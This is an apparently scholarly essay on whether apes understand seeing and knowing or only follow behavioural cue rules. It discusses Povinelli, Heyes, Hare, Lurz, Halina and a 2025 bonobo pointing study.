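That figure depends on the experimenter having the right rule in mind. If half of the 68 instead follow the rule "beg from whoever has open eyes", they will do well with this pair, and the probability after a pass is only about 0.35. The test excludes nearly all the animals with the ordered rules but hardly any that look for open eyes. Another test could use a case where the open-eyes rule fails, but an experimenter can design such a test only for a rule she has thought of.

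Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, disputes an argument that sceptics about animal mind-reading often make, that a success does not support mind-reading if a cue rule can explain it. The argument seems hasty given the invented numbers, in which a pass before training was strong evidence of understanding even though a cue rule could explain it. Whether a cue rule could explain a pass matters less than how probable the rule made the pass. Training increases that probability, but experimenters rarely know by how much.

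### The Knower and the Guesser

Early work on chimpanzees shows why researchers wanted generalisation tests. Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, describes a 1979 experiment by Woodruff and Premack on deception. A chimpanzee saw someone put food in one of two containers, which were out of reach, and a trainer then searched the one the chimpanzee seemed to indicate. A trainer dressed in green shared the food, and a trainer dressed in white kept it. The chimpanzees learned to direct the green trainer to the food and the white trainer to the empty container. They may have been trying to mislead the trainer in white, or they may have learned which container to indicate for each colour of clothing.

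Povinelli, Nelson and Boysen (1990) added a generalisation test to their experiment with four chimpanzees in Sarah Boysen's laboratory at Ohio State University. One person, the Knower, hid food in one of four cups. The chimpanzee could see that she was hiding food but not where. Another person, the Guesser, then came into the room. The Knower pointed to the cup with the food, the Guesser pointed to one of the other three at random, and the chimpanzee could search one cup. The two people swapped roles unpredictably, so the chimpanzee could not do well by always trusting the same person.

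*Following the human point* (McCreary, Jones and Kuhlmeier, 2023) reports that the chimpanzees needed more than a hundred trials before they clearly preferred the Knower's cup, and Heyes counts only two that mastered the task. Those that did may have understood that the Knower had seen where the food went. But the Knower was also the only person in the room at the time, so the rule "trust whoever was there" would have worked just as well.

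In the generalisation test, both people stayed in the room while someone hid the food, but the Guesser had a bag over his head. A chimpanzee that relied on who was present would now have to guess. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees chose the Knower's cup more often than the Guesser's, and Povinelli and his colleagues concluded that the animals were "modelling the visual perspectives of others".

The chimpanzees still got food for choosing the Knower's cup, so they could have learned about the bag during the test. When Heyes and Povinelli later examined the early trials, they found that the chimpanzees had performed at chance in the first five. So they may have learned two rules, first to trust the person who was there and then to trust the person without a bag. Povinelli and his colleagues accepted that the experiment was not compelling evidence that chimpanzees connect seeing with knowing.

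Five trials are not many, though. An animal that chooses correctly 70 per cent of the time in the long run will get three or fewer out of five right almost half the time. A chimpanzee that understood seeing might also need a few trials to realise that a person with a bag over his head can't see out, particularly if it had never worn one. So the poor start removes the main reason to think the chimpanzees understood seeing, but it is only weak evidence that they didn't.

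The chimpanzees also seem to have dealt with the bag much faster than they learned the original task. This might be a sign of understanding, but they could also have been faster because they had already learned that one of the two people was always worth following, and only needed to find out what now distinguished that person.

Results from children are another reason for caution about the task. When Povinelli and deBlois gave children a similar task in 1992, four-year-olds did better than three-year-olds, as expected if the task requires an understanding of how people come to know things. But Heyes notes that the children who consistently chose the Knower were no better than the unsuccessful children at saying what the Guesser could have seen after leaving the room. So even children may not need to think about seeing to choose the right cup.

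### Triangulation and unrewarded probes

Heyes still regards the 1990 experiment as a high point in the methods of the field, because it combined training with a test that changed the observable cues. She calls this combination triangulation. The training and the test each have an obvious weakness, but the weaknesses are different. In training, the person who has seen the food is the one who was in the room, while in the test it is the one without a bag. These cues look quite different, so an animal that has learned only about presence has no reason to prefer a person without a bag. If the animal keeps choosing correctly without interruption, and the most plausible link between the two cues is that both indicate who could see, its choices are evidence that it has a concept of seeing.

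The 1990 experiment had no way to collect enough test trials without teaching the animals the answer. Five rewarded trials are too few to measure anything well, but an animal can learn from thirty. Heyes's probe trials avoid this problem by rewarding either every choice or none, so an experimenter could add up an animal's choices over many trials as a measure of what it already knew.

Probes also have drawbacks. An animal that never gets food when a bag appears may stop trying on those trials, and one that always gets food has no reason to choose carefully. Heyes therefore proposed measuring how fast animals learn instead. After the initial training, a trainer who could see would point half of the animals to the food, and a trainer who could not see would point them to the empty place. For the other half, the trainers would do the reverse. Both groups would get rewards throughout, so both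 would have a reason to try. If the animals had a concept of seeing, those that could trust the trainer with a clear view should learn faster.

With either measure, an animal might succeed without thinking about minds. Only a person who is in the room with no bag over her head has a clear line of gaze to the food. An animal that had learned to trust people with a clear line of gaze would pass on the first unrewarded probe. Heyes recognised this objection, and so wanted the test trials to use goggles that an onlooker could tell apart only by the colour of their rims.

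She also recommended training the animals on several different examples of seeing and not seeing before the test, so that they would know what the task was about. This is sensible if the worry is that an animal understands but does not realise that its understanding is relevant. But more varied examples also make it more likely that an animal without understanding will pick up a rule broad enough to pass.

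### Seven chimpanzees and a rope

This conflict is central to a more radical criticism by Povinelli and Henley (2020) in *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences*. Their experiment was about physical force, not minds, but it involved the same seven chimpanzees as the begging studies, by then aged 19 and 20. It was a version of string-pulling, a test that other researchers had already used in over 200 studies with more than 160 species.

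A wooden block with food on it sat at the far end of a channel in a table, out of the chimpanzee's reach. The block had an upright peg on its near end. In one condition, the chimpanzee had a hooked stick that it could put round the peg to drag the block closer. In another, an experimenter draped a loop of rope round the peg and laid the near end within reach. In the condition of most interest, an untied rope went round the peg, and both its ends lay in front of the chimpanzee. Pulling one end just drew the rope round the peg and away, so the chimpanzee had to take both ends at once.

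The chimpanzees had used hooks, loops and loose ropes for years, but never in these arrangements. They got the food every time with the hook and with the loop. With the untied rope, two of the seven succeeded on the first trial and one on the second. Most then improved quickly, particularly between the third and fourth trials. Povinelli and Henley say five of the seven had mastered the trick by the fourth trial, but according to their trial records, two of the five were still making mistakes, Candy on the fourth trial and Apollo on the fifth.

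A first trial can be misleading. Mindy took both ends of the untied rope immediately, which looks like insight, but she finished holding only one end on six of her next seven trials. The other chimpanzees' improvement is also open to doubt, because most of them came to grab both lengths of the loop, where one is enough. This suggests a general habit of grabbing all the rope, although grabbing both lengths of the loop may also have saved effort. Megan, one of the two slow learners, was the only animal that always pulled a single length of the loop, yet she often began by taking both ends of the untied rope.

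Povinelli and Henley argue that the results give no reason to think the quick learners understood that the rope must tighten round the peg to move the block. A chimpanzee could simply have noticed that the block stays put when it pulls one length and moves when it pulls two. They call such reasoning "first-order", since it concerns things the animal can perceive, and reserve "higher-order" for reasoning with concepts of things it cannot perceive, such as force. They know of no theory of how fast each kind of reasoning should lead to success, so they do not accept fast learning as evidence for the higher-order kind. The number of trials is also a poor measure of speed, because a chimpanzee can learn a good deal within one trial while it watches the other end of the rope slide away.

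Povinelli and Henley go further and say that even perfect performance from the first trial would not have been evidence of higher-order reasoning. The chimpanzees had almost twenty years' experience of ropes, sacks, chains and rakes by then, and what they had learned from these may have carried over to the new arrangement. Using other materials would not have solved the problem, because a task has to resemble something in the animal's past, or even an animal with the relevant concept would not know what to do. But the task must also differ enough from that past that the animal's existing perceptual rules are no use. Researchers look for a point between these extremes by intuition, and nobody has a theory for locating it. Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, calls this the Unprincipled Titration Paradox, after the chemist's procedure of adding one liquid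 to another drop by drop until the mixture changes.

The philosopher Elliott Sober's proposal shows how hard the balance is to find. He wanted two tasks that would look different to a chimpanzee that reads only behaviour but alike to one that reads minds. One used opaque and transparent tunnels, and the other used silent and noisy trapdoors. After a critic objected, Sober conceded that the tasks might not be "different enough", since in both the chimpanzee reaches for food in a chamber with a person inside, but he hoped to adjust the details. Povinelli and Henley reply that more adjustments will only repeat the problem.

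### How good is the argument?

A reviewer of the rope paper suggested a task to which the argument might not apply. A peanut lies at the bottom of a tall, narrow tube that an ape cannot move or reach into. The ape has never seen anything like it. The tube is dry, but the cage has a drinking nozzle. If the ape fetches water in its mouth and spits it into the tube until the peanut floats up, it would seem to understand something about floating.

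Povinelli and Henley answer that the ape might only be trying to touch the peanut with water, as it would have with a stick if the experimenters had not removed them all. The peanut then moves closer, so the ape does it again. In a well-known experiment of this kind, orangutans took nine minutes on average to first spit into the tube, and much less time after that. In a later experiment, at least one chimpanzee solved the problem by urinating.

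Their answer is good, but it can be tested. An ape that only wants to touch the food with water should spit just as readily into a tube containing a food that sinks. If apes spat into that tube much less often, they would have some other reason for spitting. Povinelli and Henley could then suggest another perceptual explanation, and Tomasello and Call have complained that such explanations are ad hoc. Povinelli and Henley reply that their claim covers every experiment of this type, including those not yet designed, and so was not made up to explain a particular result.

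The claim that some perceptual rule produced an ape's behaviour doesn't predict any particular result, because it is compatible both with apes that spit at sinking food and with apes that don't. A specific rule is more useful to a sceptic because it can turn out to be wrong. Povinelli's best evidence, the chimpanzees' consistent begging from the woman with closed eyes, came from testing such a rule.

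The general claim also creates a problem for Povinelli's own view of chimpanzees. If first-order reasoning could explain flawless performance as easily as failure, then neither result shows whether chimpanzees have concepts of unobservable things. Povinelli partly accepts this. He writes that existing results are equally consistent with the presence and the absence of higher-order thinking, and that his earlier optimism about experiments needs "considerable dampening".

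Povinelli and Henley also set a very high standard by asking whether any result would make higher-order reasoning necessary to explain it. Evidence rarely meets that standard for any hypothesis. In the worked example, no result made understanding necessary, but a pass before training still raised its probability from 0.2 to 0.69. A test needs only a result that would be considerably less likely without understanding than with it. For the same reason, Heyes's comparison of learning speeds survives one of their objections. She does not need a theory of how fast animals should learn with each kind of reasoning, because she compares two groups with the same materials and history. A broad enough rule about lines of gaze could still give one group an advantage, but researchers can try to design materials that exclude that particular rule.

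Povinelli and Henley make a stronger objection when they ask where the probabilities come from. Nobody has measured how often a chimpanzee without any concept of seeing would pass a given test after a given history. That rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and in the worked example the probability of understanding after a pass falls from 1 to about 0.18 as the rate rises across that range. Researchers who find mind-reading the more plausible explanation often rely on a hunch that an animal following only a perceptual rule could not have done so well, and Povinelli and Henley are right that this hunch is not independent evidence of what such rules can't do.

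The field is divided partly because researchers disagree about these hunches. Vonk (2020) has the impression that researchers are more willing than they were around 2000 to credit chimpanzees and members of the crow and dog families with higher-order thinking, while others remain doubtful. For instance, Jelbert and colleagues concluded in 2019 that New Caledonian crows can infer the weight of objects without handling them and can represent weight as a cause. In an essay on their study, Henley asks whether the crows needed anything more than a memory of how much effort lifting things takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) describes a similar impasse over mind-reading, in which sceptics have sometimes found fault with new experimental designs before anyone had run them.

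Researchers may be able to replace some of the hunches with measurements. Heyes recommends giving the same tests with inanimate objects in place of people, and giving them to species that are unlikely to be capable of mind-reading. If such a species passes after the same training, the test was too similar to the training to be informative. If it fails and chimpanzees pass, a simple rule is a less likely explanation of the chimpanzees' success. With this comparison, researchers have a rough way to decide how different a test should be from the training, which Povinelli and Henley say is missing. It is only rough because a pigeon, for example, differs from a chimpanzee in eyesight, memory and interest in people, and could fail for any of those reasons.

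## The argument that no behavioural test separates mind-reading from behaviour-reading

Povinelli's doubts about the rope and floating-peanut tests grew out of an older argument about minds. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argued that the most popular experiments on what chimpanzees know about one another could not show whether the animals think about mental states, however carefully researchers ran them. Adding controls would not help: "Control will chase control with no end in sight". Philosophers call this the logical problem, which can be set out in four steps.

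1. No animal perceives another's mental states directly, so an animal that attributes seeing to another must do so on observable grounds, such as open eyes and a clear line to the food.
2. Given any hypothesis on which an animal predicts behaviour by attributing a mental state, one can write another hypothesis by deleting the attribution and keeping the grounds. The animal then goes straight from the grounds to the prediction.
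3. Both hypotheses lead to the same prediction from the same information, so an animal would behave in the same way whichever was true of it.
4. A test that measures only behaviour therefore cannot show which hypothesis is true.

Hardly anyone disputes that mind-readers rely on observable grounds. The claim that a mind-reader and a behaviour-reader would behave identically is less secure. It assumes that the behaviour-reader has acquired a direct link from those grounds to the prediction, and in some situations it may have had no way to acquire one.

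### Lurz's recipe

The philosopher Robert Lurz calls the rewritten version the "complementary" behaviour-reading hypothesis. As Roche explains in *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*, a mind-reading hypothesis specifies what the animal noticed, which mental state it inferred, and what it expects of anyone in that state. The complementary hypothesis is easily made by keeping the same observations, removing the mental state, and having the animal expect the same behaviour from anyone who fits those observations.

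Roche gives the example of a child who correctly predicts that her dog will run after a bone. On the mind-reading hypothesis, she notices that the dog's eyes are open and that it has a clear line of gaze to the bone, judges that it sees the bone, and believes that it usually runs after bones it sees. On the complementary hypothesis, she notices the same things, but believes that the dog usually runs after a bone when its eyes are open and it has a clear line of gaze to the bone.

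Most cue rules are not complementary in this sense. Povinelli's rules about fronts, faces and eyes used cues that do not always match whether a person can see, so experimenters could have one woman face the chimpanzee with her eyes closed and find out what guided its choice. They cannot test a complementary hypothesis this way, because it assumes that the behaviour-reader responds to the same cues as the mind-reader. It would take the woman's closed eyes as a sign that she will not respond, where a mind-reader would take them as a sign that she cannot see.

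### Food that a rival cannot see

The experiments that Povinelli and Vonk had in mind involved competition for food. Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello suspected that chimpanzees had done badly in the begging tests because they normally encounter rivals for food rather than helpful people who have it. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), Hare, Call and colleagues therefore set up contests between a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee from the same group.

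The two animals waited in rooms on opposite sides of a middle room and could look into it under their partly raised doors. An experimenter put two pieces of food in the middle room. Dominants took nearly all the food they could see and reach, so a subordinate's best chance was a piece the dominant could not see, such as one on the subordinate's side of a small barrier. The subordinate got a slight head start, so it had to choose before it could react to the dominant's choice. Subordinates strongly favoured the piece hidden from the dominant over the piece both animals could see.

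In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) varied what the dominant had seen a moment earlier, rather than what it could see now. Nine subordinates competed in 33 pairings, with 16 main trials per pair. The middle room held two cloth bags, and an experimenter put a piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one bag while the subordinate watched. The dominant's door was either ajar, so that it could watch too, or closed. In other trials, the dominant watched the fruit go behind one bag, and the experimenter then moved the fruit to the other bag with the dominant's door either closed or still ajar.

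When the subordinate had to choose, it saw the same scene in every condition: two bags, a piece of fruit and a closed door. Yet eight subordinates got more food when the dominant had not watched the hiding, and none got less. The result was the same when the dominant had missed the move. In some trials where the dominant had seen everything, subordinates stayed in their cages for the full thirty seconds and stared at the closed door.

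The subordinates' performance did not change noticeably over four sessions, so learning during the experiment is an unlikely explanation. Hare and colleagues also considered whether a dominant that watched the hiding had looked frightening. This could explain the trials with a single hiding, but not those in which the fruit moved, because the subordinate had seen the dominant watching in both versions of those trials.

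In a follow-up, a dominant watched the food being hidden, and after ninety seconds the subordinate faced either the same dominant or a different one that had been elsewhere. Seven of the eight subordinates got more food against the newcomer, and none got less. In a third experiment, the experimenters hid two pieces of fruit, and the dominant knew the location of only one. A subordinate that understood this should have taken the other piece, but the subordinates showed no reliable preference. Hare and colleagues attributed this to the changed nature of the competition.

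Heyes also worries that, in the successful tests, the amount of food each animal got may partly reflect the dominant's knowledge, because a dominant that knows where the fruit is will probably reach it faster and deter the subordinate. Whether the subordinate set out at all is a better measure. When the fruit was hidden only once, subordinates held back more often if the dominant had watched than if it had not. When the fruit was moved, six of seven did the same, but the difference was not statistically significant.

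### A replication that half succeeded

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, tried to repeat the 2000 findings with the seven chimpanzees from the begging studies, by then eleven to thirteen years old. They distinguished the food a subordinate reached for first from the food it ended up with. Only the first reach matters for whether the subordinate understands what the dominant sees, because a subordinate can end up with the hidden food just by getting what is left after the dominant takes the visible food.

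As in the original study, the subordinates ended up with more hidden than visible food, but they did not generally reach for the hidden food first. In the main barrier experiment, the subordinate more often reached first for the hidden food in four of the 19 pairs and for the visible food in eight. The subordinates in the other seven pairs showed no preference.

Fear may have affected the results. In the next experiment one female, Jadine, competed only against the dominant male, Apollo, and never reached for anything before he came in. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli therefore let the subordinates reach through a hole in a transparent door that kept the rival away. The subordinates reached for food before the rival's release in 97 per cent of trials, but still showed no preference for the hidden piece.

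Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also tested a rival explanation. Subordinate chimpanzees tend to feed along walls and beside objects, away from the open ground that dominants control, so they might prefer food near a barrier whether or not the barrier hides it. In one experiment, the preference was strongest when the barrier stood beside the food and hid nothing. But this preference was weak, and it largely disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli concluded that neither explanation fitted their results.

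The replication tested only six subordinates, and it placed the two pieces of food closer together than the original study's main barrier test did, because an early draft of that study had given the wrong distance. In the original study, however, Hare's experimenters judged which way a subordinate was heading by agreeing on it after the trial, with no video to check. Call and Tomasello's group in Leipzig has since reported further experiments of this kind, which it takes as evidence that chimpanzees understand seeing. The replication is a good reason to be unsure how strong and reliable the original effect was, but it doesn't affect the logical problem, which would remain even if every subordinate had chosen perfectly.

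### Rewriting the results

Povinelli and Vonk proposed that chimpanzees form behavioural abstractions, which are general categories of behaviour. A chimpanzee that has seen many others purse their lips and bristle their hair can recognise a threat display, and it knows that charging or hitting may follow. "Oriented towards the food" could be another category. An animal with that category can use Lurz's recipe to make the same choice as a mind-reader, as in the trials where the food was hidden once and the dominant watched.

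| Step | Mind-reading | Complementary behaviour-reading |
|---|---|---|
| What the subordinate noticed | The dominant was there, facing the fruit, when it went behind the left bag | The same |
| What it attributed | The dominant saw the fruit and knows where it is | Nothing |
| What it believes in general | Dominants go for food when they know where it is | Dominants go for food that they were facing when it reached its present place |
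| What it expects | The dominant will go to the left bag | The same |
| What it does | It stays back | The same |

Povinelli and Vonk explain the other results in the same way. When the fruit was moved behind the dominant's back, the subordinate could expect the dominant not to go to the new location, because the dominant had not been facing the fruit when the experimenter put it there. When a different dominant came in, the subordinate could reason that the animal that had been present and facing the food would go for it, but the newcomer probably would not.

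The words "its present place" matter because a chimpanzee following the simpler rule "avoid food that a dominant has faced" would also have stayed back from the moved fruit. The experiments therefore ruled out that simpler rule. A chimpanzee using the surviving rule has to keep track of which individual faced which food, and where the food was at the time. As experimenters exclude simpler rules, the remaining rule comes to resemble a description of the conditions under which someone has seen something. The recipe should produce this result, since it copies the mind-reader's own grounds.

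### One idea or many rules

Many defenders of chimpanzee mind-reading reply that their hypothesis is simpler. Suppose a chimpanzee meets others with their backs turned, their eyes closed or a barrier in front of them, and in each case it can respond by taking their food, not bothering to beg, or making a noise to get their attention. Linking every situation directly to every response takes nine rules. If the chimpanzee instead classes all three situations as "cannot see", it needs only six links, three into that idea and three out of it. With ten situations and ten responses, it needs 20 links instead of 100 rules. The psychologist Andrew Whiten has proposed that mind-reading amounts to using a mental state as an intervening variable, an intermediate idea that connects many observations to many responses.

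The arithmetic is correct, but it favours having some intermediate idea, which need not be about minds. The idea "no line of gaze" would connect the same situations to the same responses with the same six links. Heyes adds that an animal could extend a response to a new situation without any intermediate idea, because the new situation looks like a familiar one or the two have often occurred together.

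Povinelli and Vonk argue instead that behaviour-reading is the simpler hypothesis. A chimpanzee that infers seeing from orientation must already have the category of orientation, so the mind-reading hypothesis includes everything in the behaviour-reading hypothesis and adds a representation of seeing. The two sides disagree about which hypothesis is simpler because defenders of mind-reading count rules, while Povinelli and Vonk count kinds of representation. Neither count is strong evidence about how chimpanzee brains evolved.

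### Tunnels, trapdoors and being noticed

Sober tried to answer this argument by finding two tasks that only an idea about minds would connect. In earlier experiments, chimpanzees stealing food from a person overwhelmingly preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one, and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. Sober suggested that a behaviour-reader would have a separate rule for each task, while a mind-reader would make both choices for the same reason, to keep the person from noticing.

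He therefore proposed giving the tasks close together and looking for a correlation. Suppose a chimpanzee chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time in each task. If it uses two unrelated rules, it should get both right about 64 per cent of the time. Now suppose that 60 per cent of the time it thinks about being noticed and gets both tasks right, and that it guesses the rest of the time. It will still score 80 per cent on each task, but it will get both right 70 per cent of the time. The extra successes would be evidence that it uses a single idea in both tasks.

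The philosopher Kristin Andrews objects in *Snipping or Editing?* that the concept of detection need not be mental either, since litmus paper detects acid without having a mind. A chimpanzee might have learned that its thefts fail when a rival detects it, and that transparent tunnels and loud noises both lead to detection. Chimpanzees living in groups have plenty of opportunities to learn this. If behaviour-readers can have the concept of detection, the mind-reading and behaviour-reading hypotheses both predict the correlation.

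A correlation could also have another cause, such as the chimpanzee being more alert on some days than on others. Finding no correlation would be more informative, because it would count against the idea that chimpanzees choose opaque tunnels and quiet trapdoors for the same reason.

### Does a rival explanation need evidence of its own?

Halina thinks sceptics have the burden of proof the wrong way round. She borrows the idea of a severe test from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test of a hypothesis is severe if it would probably have given a contrary result had the hypothesis been false. Suppose a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more shows a runner's weight as fifty kilograms both before and after a marathon. The readings are good evidence that the runner did not lose five kilograms. They also fit the claim that the runner did not lose half a kilogram, but they are no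 evidence for it, because the scale would have shown the same figure either way.

In Halina's view, food-competition experiments severely test mind-reading, because a negative result would have counted against it, but not behaviour-reading, because its supporters can accept any result and then supply a rule to fit it. She compares this to a man who shoots at a board and then paints the target round the holes. A rival explanation should weaken the evidence for mind-reading only if it has some support of its own. Halina accepts that one early rival met this standard. The suggestion that dominants had scared subordinates away from the food was plausible because observers already knew how subordinates respond to dominants.

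She is right that anyone can invent a rule, and that its fit with a known result is very little evidence for it, but her claim about severity has a problem. Statistical tests can make it unlikely that subordinates only appeared to treat two conditions differently, but they do not show why the subordinates treated them differently. If chimpanzees are skilled at reading one another's orientation, they would probably have passed these tests with or without any idea of seeing, so the tests were not severe tests of whether they have that idea.

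The rule about lines of gaze also has some independent support. Povinelli's chimpanzees looked round a partition to find what a person was looking at, so they could evidently follow a line of gaze. And since dominants take nearly all the food they can see and reach, a subordinate has many chances to learn what happens to food in a dominant's line of gaze. The mind-reading hypothesis is also less exposed to failure than Halina suggests. When subordinates showed no preference between the two pieces of fruit, Hare and colleagues blamed the nature of the competition.

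Elsewhere Halina accepts that no single experiment can exclude the complementary hypothesis. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, argues that this difficulty applies to theories in general. The philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out that if a theory uses something unobservable to connect two observations, one can always replace it with a law that connects the observations directly. Scientists do not usually conclude from this that they have no evidence for unobservable things.

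Halina proposes considering many experiments together, using John Stuart Mill's method of agreement. If chimpanzees treat closed eyes, turned heads and opaque barriers alike, and these share no observable feature, then the chimpanzees are most likely responding to the fact that the other individual cannot see, which is common to all three. Lurz replies that they do share an observable feature, the lack of a direct line of gaze. Halina denies that any single cue is present in all the experiments. Her examples mostly seem to support Lurz, however, since eyes that are closed, turned away or behind a screen all lack a clear line to the food. The tunnel experiment is a better example for her, because chimpanzees had to choose an opaque tunnel before the person had looked at anything. A behaviour-reader would need a rule about where a line of gaze could go, as well as where it goes now.

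### Could any test decide?

Heyes objects to calling the problem "logical". She points out that even clever experiments cannot solve a logical problem, yet some of the people who use the word go on to propose experiments as a solution. She thinks the problem arises because researchers accept any behaviour rule they can imagine as an alternative explanation. In her view, they should instead draw their alternatives from what psychologists already know about attention, memory and learning, and then test them.

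She gives an example from research on people. Adults looked at a picture of a room with dots on its walls and a human figure in the middle, and had to judge quickly how many dots there were. They were slower and less accurate when some of the dots were behind the figure's back. The same thing happened when an arrow replaced the figure. This suggests that the figure's nose and chest had directed the adults' attention to one side, rather than that the adults could not help registering what the figure saw.

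The arrow experiment worked because the alternative was specific enough to make its own prediction. A complementary hypothesis makes no prediction that differs from the mind-reading one, so Heyes's approach cannot refute it directly. She can instead ask why anyone should believe that a particular animal has the rule in question. The answer varies from test to test because it depends on what the animal could have learned or inherited.

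The claim that no behavioural test could ever separate mind-reading from behaviour-reading is stronger than the claim that existing tests do not. The stronger claim is true only if a behaviour-reader is allowed any rule, wherever it came from. Suppose a chimpanzee has learned that a certain object blocks sight, and separately knows how others act when they cannot see. It could combine the two to predict the behaviour of someone it has never watched in that situation. A chimpanzee with no idea of seeing would need a rule linking the object directly to the behaviour, and it may not have learned or inherited one. In that case, a philosopher could still write the rule down, but there would be no reason to think the chimpanzee had it.

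Povinelli and Vonk do not hold the strong claim that no behavioural test could separate mind-reading from behaviour-reading. They thought a chimpanzee's choice could be good evidence of mind-reading if the animal had learned about an unfamiliar object only by wearing it, though other researchers dispute whether such tests succeed. Lurz thinks the problem cannot be solved for tests of whether animals understand simple seeing, but he and Carla Krachun have proposed an experiment on whether animals understand how things *appear* to others. In that experiment, knowing that someone has a clear line of gaze is not enough to predict what they will do.

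The weak claim is much easier to defend, at least for the food-competition experiments. Every subordinate chimpanzee has spent years watching where dominants face and what they do next. Hare and colleagues chose competition because it was natural, and Povinelli and Vonk object to it for the same reason. A natural task gives an ape that understands seeing a fair chance to show it, but an ape without that understanding is also most likely to have a suitable rule for such a task. The experiments make crude rules less credible, but they do much less to show that the ape has an idea of seeing rather than a good memory for who was facing what.

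### Bonobos and an ignorant partner

The newest evidence comes from a cooperative task that Townrow and Krupenye (2025) gave to three bonobos, close relatives of chimpanzees, in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*. A bonobo watched someone hide a treat under one of several cups while its human partner, Luke Townrow, either could see this or had his view blocked by a barrier. Townrow then asked where the food was and waited ten seconds (Smithsonian Magazine, *When Bonobos Know What You Don't, They'll Tell You*). The bonobo could get the treat only if he found it. According to the abstract (reprinted in Bownds, 2025), Townrow and Krupenye registered the study in advance and reasoned that bonobos should point sooner and more often when Townrow had not seen the hiding, if they could represent his ignorance and wanted to remedy it.

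The bonobos had 24 trials in each condition. They pointed about 1.5 seconds sooner on average, and in roughly 20 per cent more trials, when Townrow was ignorant, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Bonobos Can Tell When They Know Something You Don't*. With only three animals, the average could hide large differences between them. Catherine Crockford, who studies ape communication, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three communicated more with the ignorant partner.

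The study avoids some of the difficulties of food competition, because no dominant animal was there to frighten the bonobos or beat them to the food. Townrow told ZME Science that the two conditions differed only in whether he had seen the hiding. But an onlooker can observe whether a barrier stood between his eyes and the cups, which is all that Lurz's recipe requires. On the mind-reading hypothesis, the bonobo notices that he had no clear line to the cups during the hiding, infers that he does not know where the treat is, and points because ignorant people need to be shown. On the behaviour-reading hypothesis, it notices the same thing but points because people who had no clear line to the cups tend not to find the treat by themselves.

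The study does mean that the behaviour-reading hypothesis has to assume more. A rule about when to stay away could explain why a chimpanzee avoids food a dominant has faced, but not why a bonobo points to food for an ignorant partner. To do both, an ape needs a more general expectation that others will go to food only if they were facing it when it reached its present place. It must also use that expectation both to help a partner and to evade a rival. Apes could plausibly learn this by living with one another and with people. They might also have learned it during the study, since a bonobo that failed to point for an ignorant partner risked losing its treat. If the bonobos already responded differently to ignorant and informed partners in the first few trials, learning during the study would be a poor explanation.

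Other researchers doubt that the result is typical of apes. Tauzin, in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, cites studies with much larger samples, in which past experience could not have affected the animals' performance, and suggests that the ability to adapt communication to what others know may be specific to humans. Captive bonobos with long experience of people may have learned either to understand ignorance or to follow a very good rule about when people need help, and their pointing would look the same in both cases.

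Critics have also asked what else bonobos expect of someone who is ignorant. If bonobos understand ignorance, they might expect the person to look for information before choosing, and be surprised if the person went straight to the right cup out of fifty. Positive results would add to the list of things that an ape without any idea of knowledge must have learned separately. The recipe would still work, because people who were not facing the cups do tend to search first and seldom pick the right one out of fifty, and a bonobo could have noticed both patterns without ever thinking about what people know.

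## Why testing new subjects does not remove the problem

Captive apes with long experience of people have had many chances to notice such patterns, and few have had more than the seven chimpanzees in the begging experiments. Povinelli estimates that each went through over 15,000 test sessions of ten to fifteen trials, or at least 150,000 trials. If this practice has made their choices impossible to interpret, the natural remedy is to test animals that haven't had it.

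Experimenters who test new animals must decide whether to train them first. If they give them the same training, the new animals will reach the test in the same state as the old ones, and their success will again fit either an understanding of seeing or a cue rule. If they give them no training, failure may mean only that the animals did not grasp the task, and success may come from earlier experience or an evolved disposition. Heyes argues that even if every chimpanzee in the begging experiments had chosen perfectly from the first trial, they might simply have had a learned or inborn tendency to beg from people with visible eyes.

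New subjects could realistically pass a test because of an evolved disposition. Povinelli notes that Laurie Santos and her colleagues got very different results when they gave his tests to rhesus monkeys, for which direct eye contact is a threat. A monkey could inherit a strong sensitivity to staring eyes without understanding that others see with their eyes.

Testing more animals helps show whether the behaviour is real. In a group of seven chimpanzees, a true success rate of 60 per cent is easy to mistake for guessing, but it would be clearly distinguishable from guessing if 116 chimpanzees made four choices each. Such a rate could arise if a fifth of the animals always chose correctly and the rest guessed. Adding more animals would not show whether that fifth understood seeing or had a good rule about eyes.

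Heyes makes a similar point about collections of anecdotes. She imagines three animals that steal food from others. One grooms its victim until the victim lies back, another waits until a male is sexually excited, and the third throws something and grabs the food when the victim gives chase. Each could have learned separately when it was safe to snatch, though observers might say that all three intended to deceive.

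### Apes that people have reared

Heyes's criticism of imitation studies shows why apes that grew up with people are not ideal for a test without training, even though they are already used to human company. In 1995 Custance and colleagues taught two young chimpanzees to copy 15 gestures on the command "Do this", and then demonstrated 48 others. One chimpanzee copied 13 of them and the other 17.

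Both chimpanzees copied lip-smacking, which nobody had taught them during the study. But people had reared them, and people like to play copying games with infants and reward them with smiles and cuddles, so the chimpanzees may have learned to copy lip-smacking long before the experiment. The researchers could not rule this out, because nobody had recorded which gestures people had rewarded over the years. Other successes may have been side effects of the training, since an animal that has learned to touch its chin on command might touch its nose by a lucky error.

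In 1993, Tomasello and his colleagues compared human-reared chimpanzees with less experienced chimpanzees and with children. An experimenter did various things with 16 objects, which the subjects then got themselves. When the subjects got the objects immediately, the human-reared chimpanzees did about as well as the children. Their upbringing may have given them a better understanding of what people are doing, but they had also had more time to lose their fear of such procedures and to learn that things people handle often lead to food. A chimpanzee that is keen to get hold of a paintbrush may squeeze it just as the experimenter did, without copying anyone.

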